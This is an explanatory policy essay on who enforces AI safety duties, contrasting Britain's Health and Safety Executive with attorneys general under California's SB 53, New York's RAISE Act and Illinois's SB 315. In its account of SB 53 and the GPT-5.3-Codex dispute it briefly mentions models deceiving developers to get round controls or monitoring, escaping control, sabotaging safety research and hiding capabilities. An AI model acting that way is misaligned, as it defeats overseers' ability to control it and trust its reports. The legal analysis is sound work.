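# Specialist inspectorates and attorneys general as enforcers of AI safety duties

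## Broad safety duties and the two ways of enforcing them

AI safety duties are legal obligations on companies that build AI systems to keep those systems from causing serious harm. Like the older duties on mines, factories and car makers, they need an enforcer. Some legislatures give this job to a specialist inspectorate, a public body with technical staff who examine companies and can order changes without first going to court. The standard example is Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in England, Scotland and Wales. Other legislatures give it to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who enforces the duties by suing companies. California, New York and Illinois have done this in their laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

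### Specific rules and general duties

A general safety duty is a legal duty to achieve a safe result or take reasonable care. It leaves the method to the duty holder, the person or company on whom the duty falls. For example, a general duty might require a shopkeeper with a wet staircase to keep the stairs reasonably safe. The shopkeeper may do so with a sign, a mop, rubber treads or a repair to the leaking roof. A specific rule might instead order the shopkeeper to put out a warning sign within ten minutes of a spill, which makes compliance easy to check.

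Both kinds of law can go wrong. Customers may keep slipping even when a shop has put up the sign the rule requires. A shopkeeper under the general duty cannot be sure in advance that mopping will be enough, and may find out only when an enforcer judges the case.

Britain chose the general duty. Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* obliges every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends the protection to people outside the workforce whom the business may affect, such as customers and neighbours. Neither section names a machine or a chemical, and this has let the duties outlast the industries of 1974. In January 2026 the board of HSE (2026) noted that employers must already identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from AI. No one had to amend the Act. (The board was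 discussing employers who use AI, which is a narrower matter than the training of frontier models.)

Because the duty is so broad, someone has to decide case by case what it requires. The Act does not define "reasonably practicable", as the trade magazine SHP points out in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, and HSE finds little guidance from the courts on what the standard means. The enforcer therefore decides most of what the duty requires, through visits, guidance and choices about whom to pursue.

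### Reasonable care and reasonable practicability

Reasonable care is the older and more widespread of the two standards, and the usual one in American law. It is the care that a sensible person in the same position would take to prevent harm they could foresee. A company breaches this standard if it sees a likely danger and ignores a cheap remedy, but not if it fails to foresee a freak accident.

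The British standard shares some of this. In a passage that SHP reproduces, the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, described the employer's duty as aimed at material risks which "any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against". But the British standard favours safety more strongly. In the leading case, Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mine owner could reasonably have made the roof and sides of an underground road secure. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant relative to the sacrifice.

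HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the agency's new staff, explains how far this departs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as equivalent to the words of the Act.) The ordinary rule is to take a precaution if it costs less than the money value of the harm it would avert. The British rule is to take it unless it costs more than k times that value, where k is some number above 1. Suppose a machine guard costs £150,000 and averts harm worth £100,000. The guard fails the ordinary test, but an inspector could still insist on it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit may well not be grossly disproportionate.

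There is no simple formula for k, and HSE allows it to rise with the size of the risk. The guide gives two extreme examples: spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. Real disputes fall between these and often involve a remote chance of something very bad, where nobody can measure B with much confidence.

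In most cases inspectors compare what the duty holder does with recognised good practice instead of doing these calculations. HSE settles what counts as good practice in discussion with employers, trade unions, other departments and safety professionals. A duty holder who wants to do something else must satisfy HSE that it works at least as well. Two features of this method matter for AI. First, the guide lists new technology as a case where there may be no relevant good practice, so inspectors have to reason from first principles about risk and sacrifice. Second, HSE tells its staff not to enforce a high standard adopted by a few companies until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. If Britain applied this approach to frontier developers, one developer's unusually strict testing would not bind its rivals until the regulator's technical staff had examined it and accepted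 it as good practice.

In a prosecution for breach of the duty, section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An American attorney general who alleges a lack of reasonable care in a civil suit, however, normally has to prove it.

### The specialist inspectorate

Ministers appoint HSE's board, while the agency appoints its own inspectors. Under Schedule 2 to the 1974 Act, the Secretary of State (the responsible minister) chooses the chair and almost all the other members. The minister must consult employers' organisations before appointing three of those members, employees' organisations before appointing another three, and local authorities before appointing one.

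Section 19 allows an enforcing authority to appoint inspectors with "suitable qualifications", and HSE gives each of its inspectors a warrant that lists the laws he or she may enforce. New inspectors train at length and work under supervision until HSE considers them competent. Technical specialists also advise their colleagues on whether a precaution is good enough. According to HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025), the agency had the equivalent of 2,986 full-time staff, though by no means all of them inspect workplaces, because HSE also regulates chemicals and, in that year, the safety of tall residential buildings.

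An inspectorate's distinguishing feature is how much it can do before anyone gets hurt. An inspector can enter premises, look at the equipment and question the people who run it. If something is wrong, the inspector can serve a written notice without a judge's permission. An improvement notice orders the company to remedy a breach by a set date, and a prohibition notice orders it to stop an activity that risks serious personal injury. A company that disagrees can appeal the notice to an employment tribunal, which is independent and can overrule the inspector.

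HSE prosecutes, but it issues notices far more often. In 2024/25 it carried out over 13,200 inspections and issued over 4,400 notices, of which roughly 3,200 were improvement notices and 1,200 prohibited an activity. It completed 246 criminal prosecutions, about one for every eighteen notices, and won convictions in 96% of them.

These powers achieve little in a workplace that no inspector visits. *Protecting us?*, an article in Hazards, a British magazine that campaigns for workers' safety, says HSE inspections fell by over a third in a decade and argues that the average worker is now unlikely to see an inspector even once in their working life. Hazards is not a neutral source, but its point about coverage is fair, and an AI inspectorate with a handful of staff would face the same problem, even if it had far fewer companies to watch.

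### The state attorney general

Every American state has an attorney general. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to NAAG, the national association of these officials. Governors appoint the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature does in Maine, and the state's Supreme Court does in Tennessee. The office gives legal opinions, controls the state's litigation and enforces the law in fields as varied as antitrust, charities and human trafficking.

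California's attorney general has plenty of staff but many subjects to cover. The California Department of Justice's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025) lists nearly 6,000 authorised positions, about twice HSE's staff, including attorneys, peace officers, auditors and information technology specialists. The department's priorities include fentanyl, housing, retail theft, gun violence and the price of medicines. AI adds to these, and the office has had to acquire the expertise as it goes.

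California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has started to build technical expertise in his office. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's note to clients, reports that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". By February 2026, he was describing an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" inside his office, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). A state bill (LegiScan, *CA SB69*) would require such a program and an annual public report. A team of this kind could narrow the technical gap between attorneys general and specialist inspectorates, but it would not give the attorney general an inspector's power to order a change on the spot.

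An attorney general needs a court to enforce a safety duty. The usual first step is a civil investigative demand, a written demand for documents or answers before any suit. If these reveal a serious enough problem, the attorney general can bring a civil suit, a court case that seeks a remedy for a legal wrong without charging anyone with a crime. The suit may ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It may also ask for a civil penalty, a sum that a court or agency orders a company to pay to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. Many suits end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company agrees to future conduct and which a court or agency makes binding.

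An attorney general can act before harm occurs, since a judge may grant an injunction against a threatened injury. But the state has to persuade the judge first, and a company that disagrees can usually carry on while the two sides argue, unless the court orders otherwise.

A country can combine the two models. HSE both inspects and prosecutes. The California Department of Justice gives state agencies legal advice and represents them in court, so an agency's technical staff can find a hazard and the attorney general's lawyers can argue the case. Several American federal agencies have expert investigators and can issue orders that a company can contest before they become binding. A state could also create an AI inspectorate and have its attorney general handle companies that defy the inspectorate.

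### Four tests for an enforcer

Arguments about which enforcer is better tend to mix several complaints. It helps to separate them into four tests, each with a question that can be answered from the record of a real case.

The two ways of enforcing a safety duty differ in who decides whether a blowout valve, a braking system or an AI model's safeguards were good enough. In an inspectorate, this is ideally a specialist on the staff. In a lawsuit, it is a judge or jury with no training in the subject, who hears experts hired by each side. But having an inspector doesn't ensure that anyone outside the company judges the engineering, since the inspector may just accept the company's own calculations.

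Enforcers may apply a general safety duty inconsistently, because two competent people can weigh the same risk differently. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publishes its procedures to promote a consistent approach, but this doesn't show that it achieves one. Section 18 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 also allows other authorities to enforce parts of the law. US state attorneys general have no common superior, so each of the fifty could interpret similar wording differently, and a developer that releases one model nationwide may have to follow the strictest interpretation.

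**Speed** here means the number of days from hazard to binding order. The count should start on the day the hazard arose, because an enforcer who takes months to notice a danger has been slow, even if it then acts quickly. The count stops at an order that obliges the company to change what it does, whether a notice, an injunction or a consent order. A civil investigative demand does not stop it, since the company only has to answer. Some of the work inspectorates do is slow too. HSE completed 86% of its investigations into deaths within 12 months, which was better than its target.

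Voters, donors, ministers and the industry itself can all put pressure on an enforcer. Under section 12 of the 1974 Act, a British minister may give HSE general directions, but none about enforcement in a particular case. The government still has other means of influence. The same minister appoints HSE's board, and of the £310m HSE spent in 2024/25, £126m was covered by income and the rest by government. The agency also describes itself as playing a role in the government's "growth mission". Hazards accuses HSE's managers of adopting a light touch before anyone makes them. That is close to a charge of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense.

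An attorney general faces different pressures. An elected one answers to voters and can pursue an independent agenda, according to *AG 101* by the government-relations firm MultiState. An appointed one answers to whoever made the appointment. *Does Method Matter?* (2025), an article in the Albany Government Law Review, finds that elected attorneys general are more likely to run for higher office afterwards. That ambition can make an official more willing to take on a rich company, or more inclined to pursue a famous defendant than a dangerous one. Attorneys general also sometimes hire private law firms for a share of the money recovered, and MultiState reports that several states now require legislative oversight of the larger contracts.

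## What California, New York and Illinois let an attorney general enforce

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each require a developer to publish a plan for managing the gravest risks of its models, follow that plan, and report serious incidents to the state. If the developer fails to do any of these, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. None of the three laws contains a general safety duty like the one in Britain's 1974 Act, so an attorney general who thinks a model is dangerous has to show that the developer departed from its plan, misled the public or failed to file a required document.

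### The duties in California's SB 53

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500m in the previous calendar year.

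Most of the duties and all of the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with revenue of $400m that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report on it and tell the state about serious incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

The act deals only with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes a chatbot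 that harms many users one at a time.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The act lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer decides which capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

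Developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day of its release. Every frontier developer must report basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an attorney general could still obtain it with an investigative subpoena.

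Other information goes privately to the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. A large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It does so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

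These reports will often come too late to prevent harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The act therefore does not require a developer to report a theft it discovers before anyone has used the stolen model to hurt people. One category of incident that does not depend on injury is a model using deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

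The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives from developers, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary every year. The act does not authorise the office to inspect a developer or order a change, and does not require it to hire anyone who understands AI models. The act also does not require the office to pass reports on to the attorney general, who can sue but may never see them.

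The attorney general does have one technically informed source of his own, the developers' employees. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer who has run the tests can tell a lawyer which results to ask for, but only if the engineer is willing to come forward.

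Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty under the act, on four grounds: failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1m per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The act does not explain how to count violations, so the attorney general might argue that one broken promise produced many. It also does not mention injunctions against these breaches, though it leaves the remedies in other laws intact.

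### Keeping one's own promises

The duty to comply with the framework is the closest SB 53 comes to a duty to be safe, and the developer writes that framework. A company that promises six weeks of outside testing before each release and stops after four has broken the act. A rival that promises a week of testing by its own staff and completes it has not, although it did far less testing. A court would not have to decide whether either company did enough.

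This arrangement suits a law office because comparing a written promise with what a company did takes less engineering knowledge than judging whether a precaution was adequate. It also gives developers a reason to promise little or to keep their promises vague. The ten compulsory topics limit this somewhat, and publication allows outsiders to criticise a weak plan. Even so, the act requires a developer to describe its approach to each topic without setting a minimum standard for it. In Britain, by contrast, a company that departs from recognised good practice has to satisfy HSE that its own method works at least as well.

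The legislature's findings in SB 53 state that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But this is a statement of purpose, and the attorney general cannot sue over a breach of it.

California's legislature passed a duty of care for AI developers in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing mass casualties or comparable damage, and would have let the attorney general sue those who did not. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. After the veto, a state working group on frontier models produced a report that strongly emphasised transparency and reporting. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills,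 built the report's findings into SB 53 the following month, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

Attorney generals' offices lack technical judgement, and SB 1047 would have made that a much more serious problem. To win a case, the state would have had to persuade a judge or jury that a developer's safeguards fell short of what a reasonable developer would have done, in a field where good practice changes every few months. SB 53 mostly avoids the problem because it does not require anyone to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

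Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m. An earlier version required annual audits by independent third parties, according to LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service. Under the final act, developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to use any.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 suggests that even a law about promises can raise technical questions. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly alleged that OpenAI had violated the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold, and the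 Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own over long periods. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state".

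A lawyer can decide what the framework meant, but if OpenAI's reading is right, someone also has to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, which takes tests and people who can interpret them. The case also shows how ambiguity can protect a company. A developer that writes a loose framework can choose among its meanings later, and the act does not treat a good-faith statement as false or misleading if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thinks the law requires very little, summarising it as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

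Rob Bonta would need technologists for a dispute like this, and Cease and colleagues reported that he planned to hire some. They could tell his lawyers which test results to demand and whether the developer's interpretation of them is credible. SB 53 neither requires nor pays for such staff. Their number and quality depend on the department's budget and on how much the attorney general at the time cares about AI.

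### New York's office in the Department of Financial Services

New York has gone further towards creating a technical regulator. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). This version repealed and replaced the previous year's text. The new text, on the New York State Senate website, repeats California's sentence about due care almost word for word, again in a statement of intent.

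New York also uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500m in revenue, but its deadline for incident reports is much shorter. According to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that one has occurred, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, the definition of an incident closely follows California's, so the reporting period often starts only after someone has been hurt. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter.

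New York's amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

The main difference from California is a new office inside the New York Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office reports to the department's superintendent and can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide for insurance professionals. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay assessments that cover its administrative costs, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. A company that does not file owes $1,000 a day. The office will also assess large developers and publish a report every year, according to the magazine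 Government Technology.

In New York, the office writes the rules, receives the reports and studies the developers. The attorney general sues for the large penalties when a developer fails to report or makes false statements. This could work well if the office's staff find the problems and explain them to the attorney general's lawyers.

Opinions differ on how much the office will be able to do. PYMNTS, a business news site, cites the department's record of aggressive cybersecurity examinations and tells developers to expect document-heavy reviews and perhaps consent orders that change how they operate. The New York Law Journal (2025) notes that the department's powers over developers are narrower than the bill's sponsors had hoped. This more reserved view seems better founded. The power to make rules under a disclosure law can determine what developers must disclose and in how much detail,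 but it is a weak basis for ordering them to make a model safer.

The office also doesn't have the expertise it needs yet. Testing whether a model could plan an attack is different from examining a bank's defences against hackers, and the department will have to compete for people who can do such testing with the companies they would oversee. The assessments should help fund salaries, but they also mean that a handful of companies will pay for the office that regulates them, though a compulsory charge gives them less leverage than a voluntary contribution would.

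### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois relies on auditors outside government for technical judgement. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In most other respects it closely tracks the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

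Illinois's attorney general is better informed than California's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

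Each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and also sent to the attorney general and the emergency agency. The act also regulates the auditor's access to the developer, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a change from disclosure to independent verification, since the state no longer relies only on documents that developers write about themselves.

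Each year, an attorney general with no engineers would receive an expert auditor's account of where a developer had departed from its own plan, and could build a case on it. But the auditor measures the developer against that plan. The company in the earlier example, which promised a week of in-house testing and did it, would pass even if the auditor thought the plan hopelessly weak.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. A rule against financial interests excludes auditors who own shares in the company, but auditors still have an incentive to please the developer so that they are hired again. Even if an audit reveals a serious breach, it doesn't lead to an order, so the developer can carry on until the attorney general wins a lawsuit or reaches a settlement.

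Newsom has since signed two California bills on AI auditors, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

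The text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), includes safeguards against conflicts of interest. The agency must consider whether an auditor has enough technical expertise on staff and is free from the control of the company it assesses. An auditor may charge market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, for example after a misleading audit report. Its working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts, which brings in knowledge the state lacks and gives the industry a say in who will assess it.

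SB 813 does not require any developer to hire one of these auditors. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer may still find an audit useful because it is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A judge who cannot assess a model's safeguards might give much weight to an expert who approved them, and that could help the defendant as easily as the state.

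An earlier version of the bill would have set up a public body, the California AI Standards and Safety Commission, to provide technical expertise and risk assessments, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026*. The commission would have been the state's nearest equivalent to an inspectorate's technical staff, though without an inspector's powers. The signed act leaves it out.

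Illinois requires audits, and California will vet auditors. Both schemes should be running in 2028, when a developer could choose a California-designated auditor for its Illinois audit. No state yet employs an official who can examine a frontier model and order its developer to fix it.

### Federal attempts at pre-emption

An Act of Congress could override much of this, because under the American constitution a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it (pre-emption). SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no such law. It came closest in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

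The Trump administration has tried other ways to curb state AI laws. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is pre-empted where it conflicts with federal regulation. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects to each step and argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

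Pressure from Washington may have mattered more than these legal theories. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill much like SB 53. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

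Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. As introduced, section 9(b) would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

The bill would also create a federal power that none of those state laws contains. According to BillTrack50's summary, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and licensed verification organisations would continually assess the largest developers. A developer could request a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating the order could bring a penalty of up to $10m per violation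 per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The order resembles a British prohibition notice in that it would take effect before the developer could contest it. However, a member of the president's cabinet would make the decision, whereas in Britain an inspector does, and ministers cannot direct the inspector in a particular case.

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, and Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. If this "floor preemption" became law, someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. A 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but it is much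 harder to rank an Illinois audit against a federal assessment that covers different things. The new majorities are also short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

Industry would prefer one standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weaker for the frontier laws, which closely resemble one another and reserve their heaviest duties for companies with over $500m in revenue. But a fourth state could still add its own variation.

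Some defenders of state power would still divide AI regulation between the states and the federal government. Fiefia wants states to keep control of matters such as deepfakes and children's safety online, and the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association took a similar position in November 2026. Under that division, a federal enforcer would probably handle catastrophic risk from frontier models.

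### The free-speech challenge to disclosure laws

AB 2013, a California law separate from SB 53, requires developers of generative AI systems publicly available in the state to post a high-level summary of their training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, according to the legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (Chambers, 2026). xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it takes the company's trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels it to speak in violation of the First (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026).

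On 4 March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continued, because the company had not shown that it was likely to win. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional (Mondaq, *When Courts Become the Regulator*). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited the court's own recent decisions in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

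The outcome may depend on how strictly the court reviews the law. Under the strictest test, which few laws survive, a state must show that it has a compelling reason to make a company speak and that it requires no more speech than necessary. Courts are far more lenient with plain factual disclosures in commerce, such as the contents of a product. An article in Lawfare argues that the Ninth Circuit's approach could shape how courts treat other AI transparency laws, and that how a law is drafted matters more than many policymakers realise.

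SB 53 could be harder to defend than AB 2013, because a list of datasets is factual, while a frontier AI framework contains the developer's opinions about which capabilities could be catastrophic and what to do about them. The Ninth Circuit has been wary of compelled opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it sided with a social media company against a California law that made platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. But SB 53 concerns large-scale deaths, and a court may find that a stronger reason for disclosure than interest in training data.

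A duty of reasonable care would be less open to the objection that it compels speech, since it governs how a developer behaves without requiring it to publish anything. In moving from SB 1047 to SB 53, California dropped that duty, whose breach its attorney general would have struggled to prove, and adopted duties that developers can challenge as compelled speech. If a court struck down the duty to publish frameworks, the rest of SB 53 could survive because its provisions are severable. The attorney general could still sue over an unreported incident or a false statement about risk, but would have fewer public promises to enforce.

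## Britain's Health and Safety Executive: inspection, improvement notices and prohibition notices

Part I of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets a British safety inspector act on a danger itself and order the company to deal with it, leaving most of the argument until afterwards. California's attorney general, by contrast, has to show that a developer broke a promise, hid something or missed a filing.

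### Entry, samples and questions

Section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lists an inspector's powers, beginning with entry. An inspector can enter premises without a judge's approval at any reasonable time, or at any time if the situation seems dangerous. If serious obstruction seems likely, the inspector can bring a police officer. On any visit, the inspector can also bring other people HSE has authorised and whatever equipment is required, so a generalist who suspects a cracked pressure vessel can bring a metallurgist.

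Once inside, the inspector can examine, measure, photograph and record, and can order the company to leave part of the site undisturbed until the examination is over. The inspector can take samples of materials and of the air. If an object looks dangerous, the inspector can have it dismantled or tested after consulting suitable people about the risks. The inspector can also take the object away and keep it as evidence. A manager who is present can normally insist on watching the test.

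The inspector can also require anyone who seems to have relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. Courts can't admit those answers as evidence against the person who gave them, or against that person's spouse or civil partner. This protection doesn't extend to the employer, so a technician can describe a fault without fear of self-incrimination, and the answers can still help build a case against the company. The inspector can demand any document needed for the investigation, except legally privileged ones such as a lawyer's advice to the company.

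An attorney general's investigative subpoena provides no way to turn up unannounced with a specialist and test the equipment.

Parliament wrote these powers for factories, so they would fit an AI developer imperfectly. The powers to sample, test and seize apply to "articles" and "substances", and it is unclear whether a trained model, which is a very large file of numbers, counts as either. An inspector would probably have to rely on the power to see documents and on a broader power to require "facilities and assistance" from the people in charge. That might be enough to make a developer run a test while the inspector watched. A law written for AI would work better if it explicitly granted access to the model.

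### Improvement notices

An inspector who finds something wrong can give advice, serve an improvement notice or a prohibition notice, or start the process that leads to a prosecution. HSE has a written procedure for choosing among these, the Enforcement Management Model. The individual inspector signs the notice. *Warranted powers of HSE inspectors*, a booklet from HSE (2022), lists serving each kind of notice among inspectors' powers.

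An inspector can issue an improvement notice under section 21 if they believe that someone is breaking a safety law, or has broken one in circumstances that make a repeat likely. The notice must name the law, give the inspector's reasons and set a deadline for fixing the breach.

*HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), a note by the law firm Gordons LLP, describes a recent HSE campaign against asthma from flour dust. An inspector might decide that a bakery's extraction fans leave too much flour in the air and issue an improvement notice giving the owner two months to install better ones. The bakery can keep baking in the meantime.

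If the general safety duty is the only law at issue, the inspector must decide what was reasonably practicable, which is hard. To find the bakery in breach, the inspector has to conclude that installing better fans would not have been grossly disproportionate to the risk.

An improvement notice is also fairly slow. A company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, and the deadline for compliance cannot fall before those 21 days are up. An appeal suspends the notice until the tribunal disposes of the case or the company withdraws, so a company can delay compliance just by appealing.

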